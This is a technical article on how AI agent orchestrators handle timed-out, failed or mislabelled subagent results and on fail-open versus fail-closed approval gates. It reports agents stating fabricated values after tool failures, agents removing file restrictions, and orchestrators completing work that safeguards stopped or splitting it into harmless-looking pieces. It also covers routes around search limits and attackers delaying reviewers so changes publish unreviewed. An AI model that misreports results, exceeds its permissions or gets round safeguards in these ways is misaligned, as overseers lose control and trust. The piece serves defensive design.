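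An orchestrator that publishes whenever its list of weaknesses is empty treats a missing review as a clean one. A language model can make the same mistake when it writes a summary. If 19 of 20 reviewers report no problems and the last never returns, the model may write "no security weaknesses found" even though nobody has checked the missing reviewer's files.

If 5 percent of the code goes unreviewed because reviewers timed out, that code may be riskier than the rest. A reviewer takes longer on a large or tangled change, so it is more likely to time out. An orchestrator that assumes the unreviewed code resembles the rest is also assuming that reviewers time out at random.

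Claude Code had a related fault in which it could report results before they existed. *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211* (2026), a summary by the Japanese technology company Classmethod, describes a change to background agents "so that results are not fabricated for agents still running". Claude Code now reports an agent's status only after the agent has finished.

### Errors and fragments read as results

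Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.199 Major Updates* (early July 2026) covers a release that fixed two faults in what subagents return. According to Anthropic, some subagents had reported API errors, such as reaching a usage limit, as successful results. Others had failed silently after a rate limit or server error, and the orchestrator never received their partial work. The previous release, Anthropic's *v2.1.198*, fixed a similar problem in agent teams, so a member that stops on an API error now reports "failed" to the lead agent.

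A program that checks only whether the security review succeeded would have accepted the usage-limit message and published. The changelog lists what Anthropic changed, but not how often these faults occurred or whether they caused harm.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how much the label matters. They asked a model for exact values, such as an account balance, that it could get only from a tool, and made every lookup fail. Some lookups returned an error status, while others returned the status "ok" with unusable content. The researchers called an answer dishonest if the model presented a value that the tool's output didn't support, or gave a false reason for declining. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 86 questions for each type of failure. The first row covers 172 questions because it combines two types, server errors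 and timeouts.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A server error or a timeout | Error | 0% |
| A reply cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A reply without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Garbled text | OK | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |

The highest figure probably overstates the danger, because it includes answers that repeated "[REDACTED]" as the balance. A person would notice that, but a program copying the answer into a database might not.

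Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models longer tasks with real files and databases, and set one tool to fail in each of 2,100 runs. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38.3 percent of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the researchers kept the failing call the same and changed only its reply, the rate of wrong answers was 35 percent with partial data, about 20 percent with an empty result and 16 percent with an explicit denial.

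The two studies disagree about timeouts. Kaynar and colleagues' agents still gave wrong answers in 14.7 percent of runs after a timeout. These agents could continue with other tools and files, so they had more chances to go wrong. The study also counts any wrong answer as a fabrication, including ordinary mistakes. The two studies also used different kinds of partial data. Sethi and colleagues cut off the reply before the requested value, which made the gap obvious, whereas half a sales table can look complete. Half a security review, if it weren't marked as incomplete, would be more like the sales table.

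A mislabelled result can also spoil the steps that depend on it. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) inserted errors into chains of calculations performed by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In chains of seven stages, the kinds of error that the model never corrected spoiled five further stages. This is partly because the test was designed so that each stage used the previous answer, but many orchestrators' plans have the same structure. *Dittany* (2026) points out that parallel branches can remain sound. For example, a false security report invalidates the decision to publish, but the release notes are still usable.

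None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues audited told the model what to do when a tool fails. They reduced the rate of dishonesty from 14.1 to 0.9 percent by telling the model to write a line with the status "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer. But every lookup in the benchmark failed, so the study can't show how often this instruction would make a model reject a good result.

A general instruction to be honest helped less in Kaynar and colleagues' tests. It reduced wrong answers from 17.3 to 13.7 percent overall, but not for partial data, probably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing. When the harness detects that a reply is incomplete, it should therefore attach that label itself.

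### Old data

A security review of the previous version looks just like the one the orchestrator was waiting for. It may still be correct for files that haven't changed, but the login page has changed and needs a new review. If the orchestrator saves only "no findings", nobody can tell later which version was reviewed.

An orchestrator can also use old data by accident. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes actions that succeed even though a check immediately afterwards returns the earlier state. An orchestrator that checks whether a release went out might find no sign of it and publish it again.

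Reusing old data is safer if somebody has decided in advance how old it may be. In some sessions, for example, Claude Code can reuse a list of skills (packaged instructions) that is up to 10 minutes old. A security review can become outdated faster than that, because any change to the code may introduce a weakness. The orchestrator should therefore check that the review covers the version it is about to publish, regardless of the review's age.

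### Another model or another tool

Switching models makes sense when the first is overloaded. According to Anthropic, Claude Code lets users configure a chain of fallback models for this, and Anthropic has improved the notices shown when it switches. But the replacement may be much worse. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 68 percent of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in 19 percent and stated a wrong answer as fact in 26 percent. A security report from the weaker model could look just as convincing, so the report should identify the model that wrote it.

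If the first model's safeguards flagged the request, switching to another model may produce an answer that nobody should have received. Claude Code can switch models automatically after a flagged message, and Anthropic extended this to more configurations on 27 and 30 October 2026. Since 4 November, a subagent stops instead of switching if the user has chosen "Ask each time" for these switches.

That change respects the user's choice, but it also gives the orchestrator another missing result to handle. Some of these stops will be unnecessary, because safeguards also flag harmless requests. Switching models automatically can be a reasonable response to such mistakes if the developer has chosen a suitable second model. An orchestrator that sends the refused task to another company's model on its own initiative has no assurance that the model is suitable.

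It helps to record why the first model gave no answer. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that uses a backup model for both empty and safety-filtered responses. An empty response may be a technical fault, while a filtered one reflects a decision about content. The difference hardly matters for the benchmark questions in the paper's experiments, but a company that reviews its orchestrator's work would want to know which one happened.

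Agents can also get around limits by switching tools. Since 21 October, the notice Claude receives when it has used up its web-search budget has also included an instruction not to query search engines through a browser or by operating the computer. Looking for another route is useful when a tool has broken, but it defeats the limit when somebody has restricted the tool.

### The orchestrator does the work itself

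An orchestrator can often do a subagent's job well. In *OrchestraBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the calculations itself when its tool failed, and got the right answer in all 30 runs. When *OrchestraBench* presented the same calculations as a loan-approval process, it succeeded in only 21 of 30. Both versions had an exact answer to check against, unlike a security review.

The orchestrator may also have wider permissions than the subagent. Suppose the company gives its security reviewer read-only access to files because strangers contribute some of the code and could hide instructions to AI agents in it. A reviewer that obeyed such an instruction could do little damage. If the orchestrator reads the same file and obeys the instruction, it could use its access to the publishing system to release the attacker's code to every customer.

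Kaynar and colleagues found that a capable agent can be very good at removing restrictions. In some tasks, the agent needed a file it had no permission to read, and the experiment normally prevented it from changing the permission. When the researchers allowed the change, DeepSeek-V4's accuracy rose from 10 to 82 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0 to 4 percent. The researchers count this as a successful recovery, but in a company, somebody may have restricted the file on purpose, and the more capable agent would be more likely to expose it.

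Anthropic changed Claude Code's instructions for a similar situation on 6 November. When safeguards stop a subagent, Claude should now retry with a narrower prompt or tell the user, instead of doing the work itself. If the orchestrator took over, it might complete the work the safeguards had stopped, perhaps because its wording or context did not trigger them.

A narrower prompt can help if the original asked for too much. For example, the release orchestrator might have asked for a working attack on each weakness when a description would have been enough. But an orchestrator could also use narrower prompts to split a forbidden task into pieces that each seem harmless. Developers should therefore limit these retries, and the orchestrator should tell the user about the original stop even if a retry succeeds.

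### AgentGate's fallback rules

In these examples, a model often chooses the fallback. *AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives fixed rules for a router, a component that decides which agent should handle a request. A small model first chooses whether to call one agent, plan work for several, answer directly, or escalate, which means refusing or deferring the request, for example for safety or privacy reasons. If it chooses to call or plan, a second stage selects the agents and fills in details such as dates.

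AgentGate's first stage decides whether to call an agent. Rules can override that stage, or replace it if it fails, for example by producing malformed output. If a request has sensitive or unauthorized content, AgentGate escalates it. If the request describes a sequence of steps and at least two agents are available, AgentGate plans for several agents. If neither rule applies and the first stage has failed, AgentGate calls an agent if it has any candidates, and otherwise answers directly. It can therefore call an agent without a valid decision from the first stage to do so.

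Cheng and colleagues describe this fallback as a conservative safeguard. It checks for sensitive content first, but the check relies on a predefined set of cues. In their benchmark, a separate router built from handwritten rules caught none of the requests it should have escalated, while AgentGate with the model Qwen2.5-7B caught all of them. The fallback's cues may be better than that router's, but they have to work without the first-stage model when it fails.

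If the second stage doesn't select a valid agent, AgentGate chooses the candidate whose description shares the most words with the request, giving extra weight to some handpicked terms. Suppose a user writes "Cancel the hotel booking", and the two candidates are described as "make a hotel booking" and "change or cancel reservations". The first description shares two words with the request and the second shares one, so without extra weight for "cancel", AgentGate would send the cancellation to the agent that makes bookings.

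AgentGate also has a confidence check that may prevent some of these errors. If the small model's confidence is below a threshold, a larger model in the cloud repeats the process. The published algorithm then accepts the cloud model's result even if that model's confidence is also low. That may be fine for a weather query, but asking the user would be safer for a flight booking.

### Amazon's case against fallback

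AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why Amazon almost never uses fallback in its services. It defines fallback as using a different mechanism to get the same result, and failover as repeating the work on another copy of the same service. By these definitions, starting a second security reviewer is failover, while having the orchestrator do the review is fallback.

The article's main example is an outage around 2001, after Amazon's shopping site began to show shipping speeds. The database couldn't handle all the requests, so engineers gave each web server a cache, a local store of answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

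This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up under the load. The whole site went down because its servers were waiting for the database. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped worldwide too.

The fallback had contained a hidden fault from the start. Simulating a single cache failure wouldn't have revealed it, because the overload required many caches to fail together. The fallback also made the outage far wider, since without it customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

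AWS also questions keeping a worse method in reserve. If the backup is more reliable than the usual method, engineers should use it all the time. If it is slower or less reliable, switching to it adds a second problem when the system is already in trouble.

AWS prefers to make the main method more reliable, or to return an error and let the caller handle it. It also sends some data to servers in advance, such as login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so a short fault in the delivery system doesn't matter. Where a second method is necessary, AWS recommends running both continuously so that engineers know both work.

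### A reduced service can be better than none

The 2001 outage also supports using a simpler fallback. Amazon would have been much better off showing pages without shipping speeds. That reduces the service, but leaving out one line adds no load to the database and is easy to test. The plain list of changes that can replace the release notes is the same kind of fallback.

AWS accepts that some systems need a fallback, and advises engineers to run it in production as often as possible. Since 10 November, Claude Code's fast mode on Vertex, Google's cloud service for AI models, has fallen back to standard speed if Vertex rejects the faster option. This fallback is easy to justify because the user still gets an answer and ordinary sessions already run at standard speed all the time.

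After Anthropic permanently removes fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 November, requests for that mode will return an error instead of falling back to standard speed. The error will interrupt work, but it will also alert developers that their setting no longer has any effect.

A reduced service is safe only if the remaining service is still acceptable and users know what is missing. With the label "Security review unavailable", users know what is missing, but publishing the output would still make the review a fail-open gate, one that lets work through when the check doesn't run.

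### Do these arguments apply to agents?

Amazon's engineers were writing about code written before the failure. An agent may invent its fallback on the spot, which makes their argument about rarely used code stronger. Engineers can't test or review an improvised plan in advance, and the agent may choose a different one next time.

Agents have an advantage over fixed code because they can adapt to the particular failure. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, a tool that returned "not found" kept returning it on every retry. Agents still got the right answer in 59 percent of those runs. This rate may be higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers built another route to the answer into every task.

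Developers can't test every plan an agent might invent, but they can cause the same failure many times and count the results, and they can check the agent's answers. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combined a stronger model with code that compared answers with the tools' output. Correct answers rose from 46 to 56 percent, and wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17 to 11 percent. The monitor helped least with partial data, where wrong answers stated as fact fell only from 38 to 32 percent. The monitor started working only after an error appeared, and a reply with missing rows often produced no error.

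Agents could also cause an outage like Amazon's. Copies of the same model with the same instructions will often choose the same substitute. Suppose a company's main model is handling 400 requests per minute and its backup is handling 100. If the main model fails and every agent switches, the backup's load rises fivefold, to 500 requests per minute. An orchestrator that does the work itself avoids this surge, but it may have to do the tasks one at a time. Twenty reviews at the earlier average of 6.6 minutes each would take 2 hours and 12 minutes.

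AWS's question about why the backup isn't the normal method is a useful test of whether the orchestrator should take over a task. The answer depends on why it delegated the task. If it delegated the release notes to save time, it can write them itself and lose only time. If the company wanted an independent security review from an agent with few permissions, a review by the orchestrator would be neither independent nor protected by those limits. For such tasks, the harness can withhold the necessary tools from the orchestrator, so that it has to report the missing review.

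## What should happen when the missing answer is an approval or a safety check?

An orchestrator may be able to replace missing release notes with other text, but no text can replace a missing approval, because what it lacks is permission. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) gave computer security its usual rule for this, the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless it finds a positive reason to grant it.

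The principle was written for computers with many users, but it applies equally well to an agent that publishes code. "Publish if the reviewer approves" and "publish unless the reviewer objects" give the same result as long as the reviewer answers. If the reviewer hangs, the code stays unpublished under the first rule but is published under the second.

Part of the argument for the principle is that people notice a fault sooner when it blocks work than when it lets work through. If a gate needs a positive answer, a fault blocks legitimate work and someone complains. A faulty gate that blocks work only when there is an objection lets everything through, and nothing seems to be wrong.

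When an approval or safety check hasn't responded, an orchestrator can withhold the action by either waiting or refusing. Waiting leaves the subagent blocked and may hold up a join, while refusing gives the subagent an error and lets it do something else. Both are fail-closed, and which is better depends partly on the kind of check that hasn't responded.

| Gate | Common reasons for silence | If it fails open | If it fails closed |
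| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | The person is away or never sees the request | The agent takes absence for consent | The work waits, perhaps overnight, or goes on without the action |
| An automatic reviewer | An outage, an overload or a malformed answer | Many actions run unchecked at the same time | Every agent that relies on the reviewer is held up at once |
| A script | A crash, a missing file or a stalled network call | Actions run unchecked until somebody reads the logs | The same action fails every time until somebody fixes the script |

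### Questions that answer themselves

In Claude Code, the model can stop and ask the user a multiple-choice question, such as which database to use. According to nocode.tech, version 2.1.198 put a time limit on these questions. After 60 seconds without a reply, the model received a message that the user might be away, with the instruction "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." The user saw a countdown only in the last 20 seconds. If the user stepped away after answering only some of a set of questions, Claude Code submitted just those answers.

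Thariq, the Claude Code engineer who made the change, explained on Hacker News that questions had been blocking long jobs unexpectedly. Another user agreed that this was a problem, having left the agent to work for hours and returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask something. Thariq wrote that the time limit should have been optional and listed in the changelog. Thariq also acknowledged that some users treated the question tool as a safety gate, although it was not designed as one.

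An agent can use the same tool to ask which database the tests should use and whether to delete the old one. Only the first question has a harmless default. Claude Code separately requests permission to use tools, but a user who has already allowed database commands may be relying on the question as a last chance to say no. Since the program can't reliably tell these uses apart, it should treat any question as a possible request for approval.

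Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) dates to 3 July. Claude Code now waits for an answer to its questions unless the user opts into a time limit. Classmethod advised readers with unattended workflows to check how this affects them, presumably because a job that used to continue may now stop.

The blog post *make claude code wait for your answer again* lists three options for the time limit: 60 seconds, 5 minutes and 10 minutes. Claude Code reads the setting only from the user's own settings file, which is sensible because otherwise a project downloaded from a stranger could turn on automatic answers. Tsukuboshi, in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, recommends choosing a limit that suits the task and not relying on it too heavily.

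On 9 November, Anthropic closed what looks like a related loophole. An application that runs Claude Code can answer questions for the user, and its answer could apparently include an undocumented field called "afkTimeoutMs" ("afk" means "away from keyboard"). Claude Code now denies any answer that sets this field.

A bug in Cursor had a similar effect. DevinBaillie (2026), in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, described an agent that received the message "Questions skipped by the user" when the user had skipped nothing. The message was identical to the one for a real skip, so the agent carried on. In eight tests, it took from 18 minutes to more than three hours to arrive, and in one earlier case it took 44 seconds. At least once, it arrived while the user was typing an answer. Another user returned to find that the agent had changed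 the files while the questions were still on the screen.

Cursor's staff traced the fault to dropped connections. If the connection closed while a question was pending, the program recorded an empty result, which it then treated as a skip. It seems nobody had decided that the gate should fail open. DevinBaillie asked for a separate timeout message, but Cursor chose to keep the question open when the connection drops, starting with version 3.10. That removes the known cause, but a separate message would still have been useful in case some other fault produces an empty result.

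### When nobody is there to approve

Permission requests are meant to block unapproved actions, so products usually hold the action until somebody answers. Anthropic says a request in its developer toolkit pauses the agent until the developer's application responds. The action can't run without approval, but the agent hangs if the application never responds.

OpenAI's Codex avoids this wait by returning an error when it can't show anyone the request. Claude Code gained a similar option, the "denyInsteadOfPrompting" setting, on 6 November. Until then, a tool call that needed permission waited at the prompt. With the setting on, Claude Code denies the call and continues the turn, in subagents as well as in the main session.

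This option doesn't make the action any safer, since the action didn't run before either, but 19 finished subagents no longer wait all night for somebody to answer the twentieth's request. During the day it may be a poor choice, because it turns a request the user could have answered in two seconds into a failed step.

Developers should also check that the approval requirement is still active. Codex applies the parent session's current approval settings to every subagent it starts, even if the subagent's own configuration file sets different defaults. For example, if a user has switched approvals off for the session, a security reviewer whose configuration file requires them will still start without them.

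A gate also has to check that an approval came from someone entitled to give it. A false approval is harder to catch than a missing answer because a timeout won't detect it. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183* lists a fix for a bug where Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic notices from other services) as keyboard input. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions, such a message could approve a pending action. In the discussion that Thariq joined, one user reported that clicking the terminal window to bring it to the front had registered as an approval.

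Approvers also need to see what they are approving. Since 30 October, Claude Code has not let users approve a recently blocked call that they can't read in full, for example because the terminal window is too short.

### Automatic reviewers

People are slow to respond and often away, so OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a model as the reviewer. A Codex agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that decides whether the first may do something outside those limits. The reviewer sees the exact action and a shortened record of the conversation, and it can run read-only checks. Actions the sandbox already allows need no review.

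Codex runs the action if the reviewer approves it, which implies that a timeout or an error leaves it undone. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial, and tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. After a denial, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, but to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. After a timeout, nobody has judged the request, so it may deserve another try. An agent that confused the two could abandon legitimate work after a timeout, or keep asking after a denial until it got a different answer.

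To prevent endless requests, Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the turn's last 50 reviews. The second limit is needed for agents that mix refused requests with harmless ones, because any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. As OpenAI describes them, both limits count only denials, so an agent whose requests keep timing out might never reach either. An orchestrator should therefore have a separate limit on timeouts.

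A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer considers this approval but still checks the action, and it can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. OpenAI warns that the reviewer can make mistakes, especially in unusual situations or when someone tries to deceive it.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does a similar job. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Auto mode is now the default on several Anthropic plans, so for many users a model gives most approvals.

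Claude Code can run this check on a server, but the server can't check every call. Claude Code used to fall back on a built-in classifier for users who had turned off telemetry (usage reporting) or the fetching of feature settings. Since 6 November, it has asked the user or denied the call instead. Users can still choose the built-in classifier, and nothing has changed for those who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

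The earlier arrangement still had a classifier check the call, so it wasn't fail-open. Anthropic didn't give a reason for the change. One possible concern is that anyone able to disrupt the server's check could have chosen which classifier judged an action. That would matter only if the built-in classifier were easier to deceive, which isn't clear.

Since 3 November, Anthropic's Claude Code has also shown a notice when the check has no answer for a subagent's tool call. Previously nothing appeared in the main view, so a user could easily have mistaken a missing answer from the check for a slow subagent.

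### Scripts

Developers can also write gates as code. In Anthropic's toolkit, a hook callback is a function that runs at a set point, such as just before the agent runs a command. A company could use one to block any release that has no security report attached. Until 3 November, if a callback failed, the action went ahead. Developers can now set "onFailure" to "block", so that a failed callback stops the action. The changelog lists this as an addition, so without the setting, the action presumably still goes ahead when a callback fails.

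Failing open makes sense for many hooks. If a callback only logs each command, a full disk shouldn't stop the agent. But the harness can't distinguish a logging function from a safety check unless the developer labels them, and a developer who tested the safety check only while it worked would never have seen it fail open. Callbacks also need a time limit, because one that hangs hasn't failed until something ends it.

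An orchestrator can also pass the decision to the next gate. Since 30 October, auto mode in cloud sessions of Cowork, another Anthropic product, has treated a hook's approval of an MCP tool call as no answer, so the classifier or a permission prompt decides instead. An orchestrator could do the same when a script returns no answer, provided that the last gate defaults to refusal.

### What refusal costs

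The main objection to fail-closed gates is that they stop good work as well as bad, and most work is good. Suppose a task needs 40 approvals from an automatic reviewer that fails to answer 1 percent of the time. Even if every request is legitimate, 33 percent of tasks will be blocked at least once. Users who are interrupted needlessly that often may switch the gate off and lose its protection.

On 3 November, Anthropic added a check to Claude Code that asked the user before a web or shell tool call sent the account's email address over the network. On 9 November, it narrowed the check to one type of shell command, which Claude Code now refuses without asking. According to the changelog, other commands and scheduled runs no longer stop at the approval prompt.

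Refusal also lets anyone who can delay the check block the action. An attacker who slows the security reviewer past its time limit can stop a release if the gate fails closed, or get it published unreviewed if the gate fails open. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about safety checks with a capped budget, where failing open lets attackers bypass the check and failing closed denies service to legitimate users.

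For most gates, a bypass is worse than a delay. Suppose the security reviewer times out on 1 percent of changes at random. With a fail-open gate, a malicious change has a 1 percent chance of going out unreviewed. If its author can cause the timeout, the chance is close to 100 percent, so the rate of accidental timeouts in the company's logs is a poor measure of the risk. With a fail-closed gate, the same attacker can only hold up releases, and somebody will notice that. The delay matters most when the release is an urgent security fix.

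### How to continue without opening the gate

The simplest answer to the objection is to retry the request. If the reviewer's failures are independent, a single retry cuts the share of unanswered requests from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and the share of 40-approval tasks with at least one refusal from 33 percent to 0.4 percent. But failures often share a cause, so the orchestrator should retry only a few times. If it still gets no answer, it should record that the reviewer did not respond, rather than record a denial.

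While waiting for the approval or safety check, the orchestrator can still do work that is easy to undo. It can build the release, install it on a private test server and save the announcement as a draft, but it can't publish. The developer should list the permitted actions in advance, because a model in the middle of a task may too readily classify its next step as reversible. For example, installing a release on a test server can't usefully be undone if customers can download it from there.

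A well-chosen list also reduces the number of approvals that can go missing. OpenAI recommends that users who face too many reviews adjust the sandbox before making the reviewer more lenient. They can let the agent write to one more folder or run one more specific command, such as "cargo test", which runs a project's tests. OpenAI warns against approving every command that begins with "python", because almost any program could then run without review.

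The orchestrator can also ask a person. It should tell them that the automatic reviewer gave no answer, because they may otherwise assume that the reviewer has already checked the action. If the first person doesn't reply, the orchestrator can ask a second. If nobody replies in time, it should refuse the action and report why.

### When stopping is itself unsafe

Refusing every action is safe only if doing nothing is safe, which may not be true for a robot. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a gate for robots controlled by a language model. An operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits, with an expiry time. A fixed program compares each action the model proposes with the mission, and a separate gate checks that the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if the action passes both checks.

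This gate normally fails closed. It rejects the action if the mission has expired, if the information about the robot's surroundings is out of date, or if the checking program hits an error. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against a controller that carries out the model's raw command when the gate crashes. They recommend placing the gate between the model and the motors so that no command can bypass it.

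But a robot arm that is pressing on a person or something fragile shouldn't just freeze. The design allows a small set of emergency actions that the operator authorizes in advance. The robot may stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for each action, and none of the actions lets the robot continue its mission.

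The conditions matter because an attacker can fake an emergency to make the robot stop or return to base, as one of the attacks in the paper does. In an early trial, the mission allowed a return to base but omitted the low-battery condition, so the gate accepted a return that it should have rejected. Once the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 attacks that used false instructions to try to change the robot's mission. Qwen2.5 7B proposed an unauthorized action in 86 of its 120 trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 23 of its 120. The gate rejected all 109. The gate was working in these trials, so they don't show how well the emergency actions would work if it failed.

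A release orchestrator could have a similar list. If the security reviewer hangs while attackers are exploiting the current version, the orchestrator might be allowed to take the affected page offline, cancel a stolen password, or return to an earlier version that passed review. Each of these actions needs conditions too, because an attacker who could trigger a rollback at will might choose a version with a known weakness.

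### A failed check is not a verdict

Gao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *AGM*, studied checks that decide whether a step has succeeded. Their robot arm repeats an action a set number of times, such as putting five cubes in a bin, while a program tracks progress and moves on only when sensors and camera images confirm the last step. In one simulated task, the robot succeeded in 100 percent of runs with this rule and in 32 percent when the program counted every attempt as a success. The rule made little difference in the bin task (84 versus 82 percent), because a cube released over a bin nearly always lands in it.

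On the physical robot, the program had to query another machine for its checks, and a query could fail in transit. When one did, the program received a marker that meant neither success nor failure, left its record of progress unchanged, and tried again after a pause. Gao and colleagues' rule is that the program never makes up a verdict when a query fails. Cursor's program did make one up when it treated an empty result as a skipped question.

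An orchestrator can follow this rule by storing "approved", "denied" and "no answer" as separate values. If it stores only true or false, the programmer has to record a missing answer as one of them, and later steps can't distinguish it from a real approval or denial. Gao and colleagues discarded every run in which a query failed, so their success rates don't show how well holding and retrying works.

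Their experiment also shows that rejection can be risky. If a cube is in the bin but the check rejects the placement, the arm adds another cube and spoils the count. The program therefore accepts a placement in the bin if the check estimates at least a 5 percent chance that it succeeded. For placements on a flat target, which the arm can redo, it requires 50 percent. When the researchers removed this difference, success with the bin fell from 84 to 74 percent. Similarly, an orchestrator that treats a missing bank confirmation as a failed payment may pay the invoice twice.

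AGM also has a rule that would be dangerous in a safety gate. After two or three rejections in a row, depending on the step, the program advances anyway, so that a faulty check can't stall the robot forever. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this avoids a stall at the risk of a wrong count. That is reasonable for a robot handling cubes, but a release orchestrator with the same rule would publish code that the security reviewer had rejected three times. In Codex, by contrast, three denials in a row end the agent's turn.

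## How can a safe failure mode be chosen and tested?

A developer can choose most fallbacks before the orchestrator starts. The choice depends mainly on what the missing result was needed for and how easily the company could undo the next action.

### The role of the missing result

Some results are optional information, such as the release notes. Without them, customers know less about the new version, but the version itself is the same. Other results are required inputs, which the next step can't work without, such as the bank details for an invoice. Others are gates, such as the security review.

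A subagent's result can also control a process that is already running. Suppose the company releases each new version to 5 percent of its customers and then to more every hour, while a subagent watches for errors. If that subagent hangs, the version keeps reaching more customers while the orchestrator waits.

When a result has two roles, the developer should plan for the stricter role. The test results might supply a line in the release notes, but they also determine whether the release can go ahead.

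An action is easy to undo only if the company can reverse its whole effect in time. Editing a draft is usually easy to undo, but publishing a version isn't, because some customers will install it before the company can withdraw it.

| Role of the missing result | Next action is easy to undo | Next action is hard to undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optional information | Continue and disclose the gap | Retry once if there is time, then continue and disclose the gap |
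| Required input | Retry; if that fails, do only read-only work | Retry; if that fails, pause, save state and ask a person by a deadline |
| Gate | Retry, and meanwhile do only work that doesn't need the gate's approval | Hold the action and ask a person by a deadline; stop if nobody answers |
| Control of something in motion | Pause it and save state | Bring it to a planned safe stop and alert a person at once |

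A gate still needs an answer even when its action is easy to undo. But waiting for a person may not be worth the trouble, so the orchestrator can drop the action and report that it did so.

In the last row, the gradual release can pause at 5 percent. A subagent that moves customer records to a new database and deletes the originals needs a more careful stop, because halting between the copy and the deletion could leave two versions of a record. The developer might have it finish the current record before stopping.

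The developer should assign each subtask a row and a column in advance, and the harness should enforce that assignment. If a subtask has no entry, the harness can treat the subtask as a gate on an action that is hard to undo. This will sometimes cause a needless delay, but the developer will learn from the delay which entry is missing.

### When a retry helps

A retry can supply a reply that didn't arrive, but if the problem is outdated data, it may fetch the same data again. In *AgentCheck* (2026), Mazumder and Lia ran five agents with their real tools, recorded the tools' replies, and then repeated the runs with one of 12 types of fault. For the weakest agent, retries raised success on timeout faults from as low as 30 percent to 100 percent. With outdated data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever remedy the researchers tried.

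Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested an orchestrator that matches its response to the type of failure, such as retrying after a timeout, repairing a badly formed request, or fetching newer data. It completed 98.8 percent of 100 test tasks, compared with 94.5 percent for an orchestrator that only retried and 93.8 percent for one that replanned the whole task. The gap was wider with a single recovery attempt, at 94.0 percent against 85.3 and 88.2 percent. The main test used simple, predictable tools and faults that fitted the orchestrator's categories, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

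Retries also need a limit. *MASTA* (2026) describes agents that use Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols. Each Tamarin call is limited to 5 minutes and each task to an hour. Calls timed out 29 times, affecting 14 of the 149 tasks. After a single timeout, the agent revised its work and ran the check again. After repeated timeouts, another agent decided whether to allow more attempts or reassign the work. All 14 tasks finished within the hour. Repeating these calls was safe because Tamarin only analyses a file, but retrying a payment would need the precautions described earlier.

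### A join that labels every outcome

The orchestrator can apply the table only if it knows which results are missing and why. This pseudocode shows a join that returns a label for every subagent:

```
join(subagents, deadline):
    outcomes = empty table

    while some subagent has no outcome and the deadline has not passed:
        wait for a message, an expired limit or the deadline

        if subagent s sent a message but already has an outcome:
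            log the message as late and flag any new problem
        else if s returned a result:
            if it covers the whole task:    outcomes[s] = COMPLETE, result
            else if part of it is usable:   outcomes[s] = PARTIAL, result, gaps
            else:                           outcomes[s] = FAILED, "no usable result"
        else if s reported an error:        outcomes[s] = FAILED, error
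        else if s confirmed cancellation:   outcomes[s] = CANCELLED, reason
        else if s reached its time limit:   outcomes[s] = TIMED_OUT, last activity

    for each subagent s with no outcome:
        if s is waiting for an answer:      outcomes[s] = BLOCKED, question
        else:                               outcomes[s] = TIMED_OUT, last activity

    for each subagent s labelled TIMED_OUT:
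        ask s to stop, and record whether it confirmed
    return outcomes        # always one entry per subagent
```

The table starts empty but always has one entry per subagent when the join returns, so the orchestrator can't mistake a missing security review for an empty list of weaknesses. A review counts as complete only if it names the version and files the reviewer read. The orchestrator accepts "no weaknesses found" from a review that includes this information and treats an empty reply without it as a failure.

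"Complete" doesn't mean "approved". A complete review may list ten weaknesses, so the publishing step needs its own test:

```
may_publish = review.label == COMPLETE
              and review.version == version_to_publish
              and review.verdict == APPROVED
```

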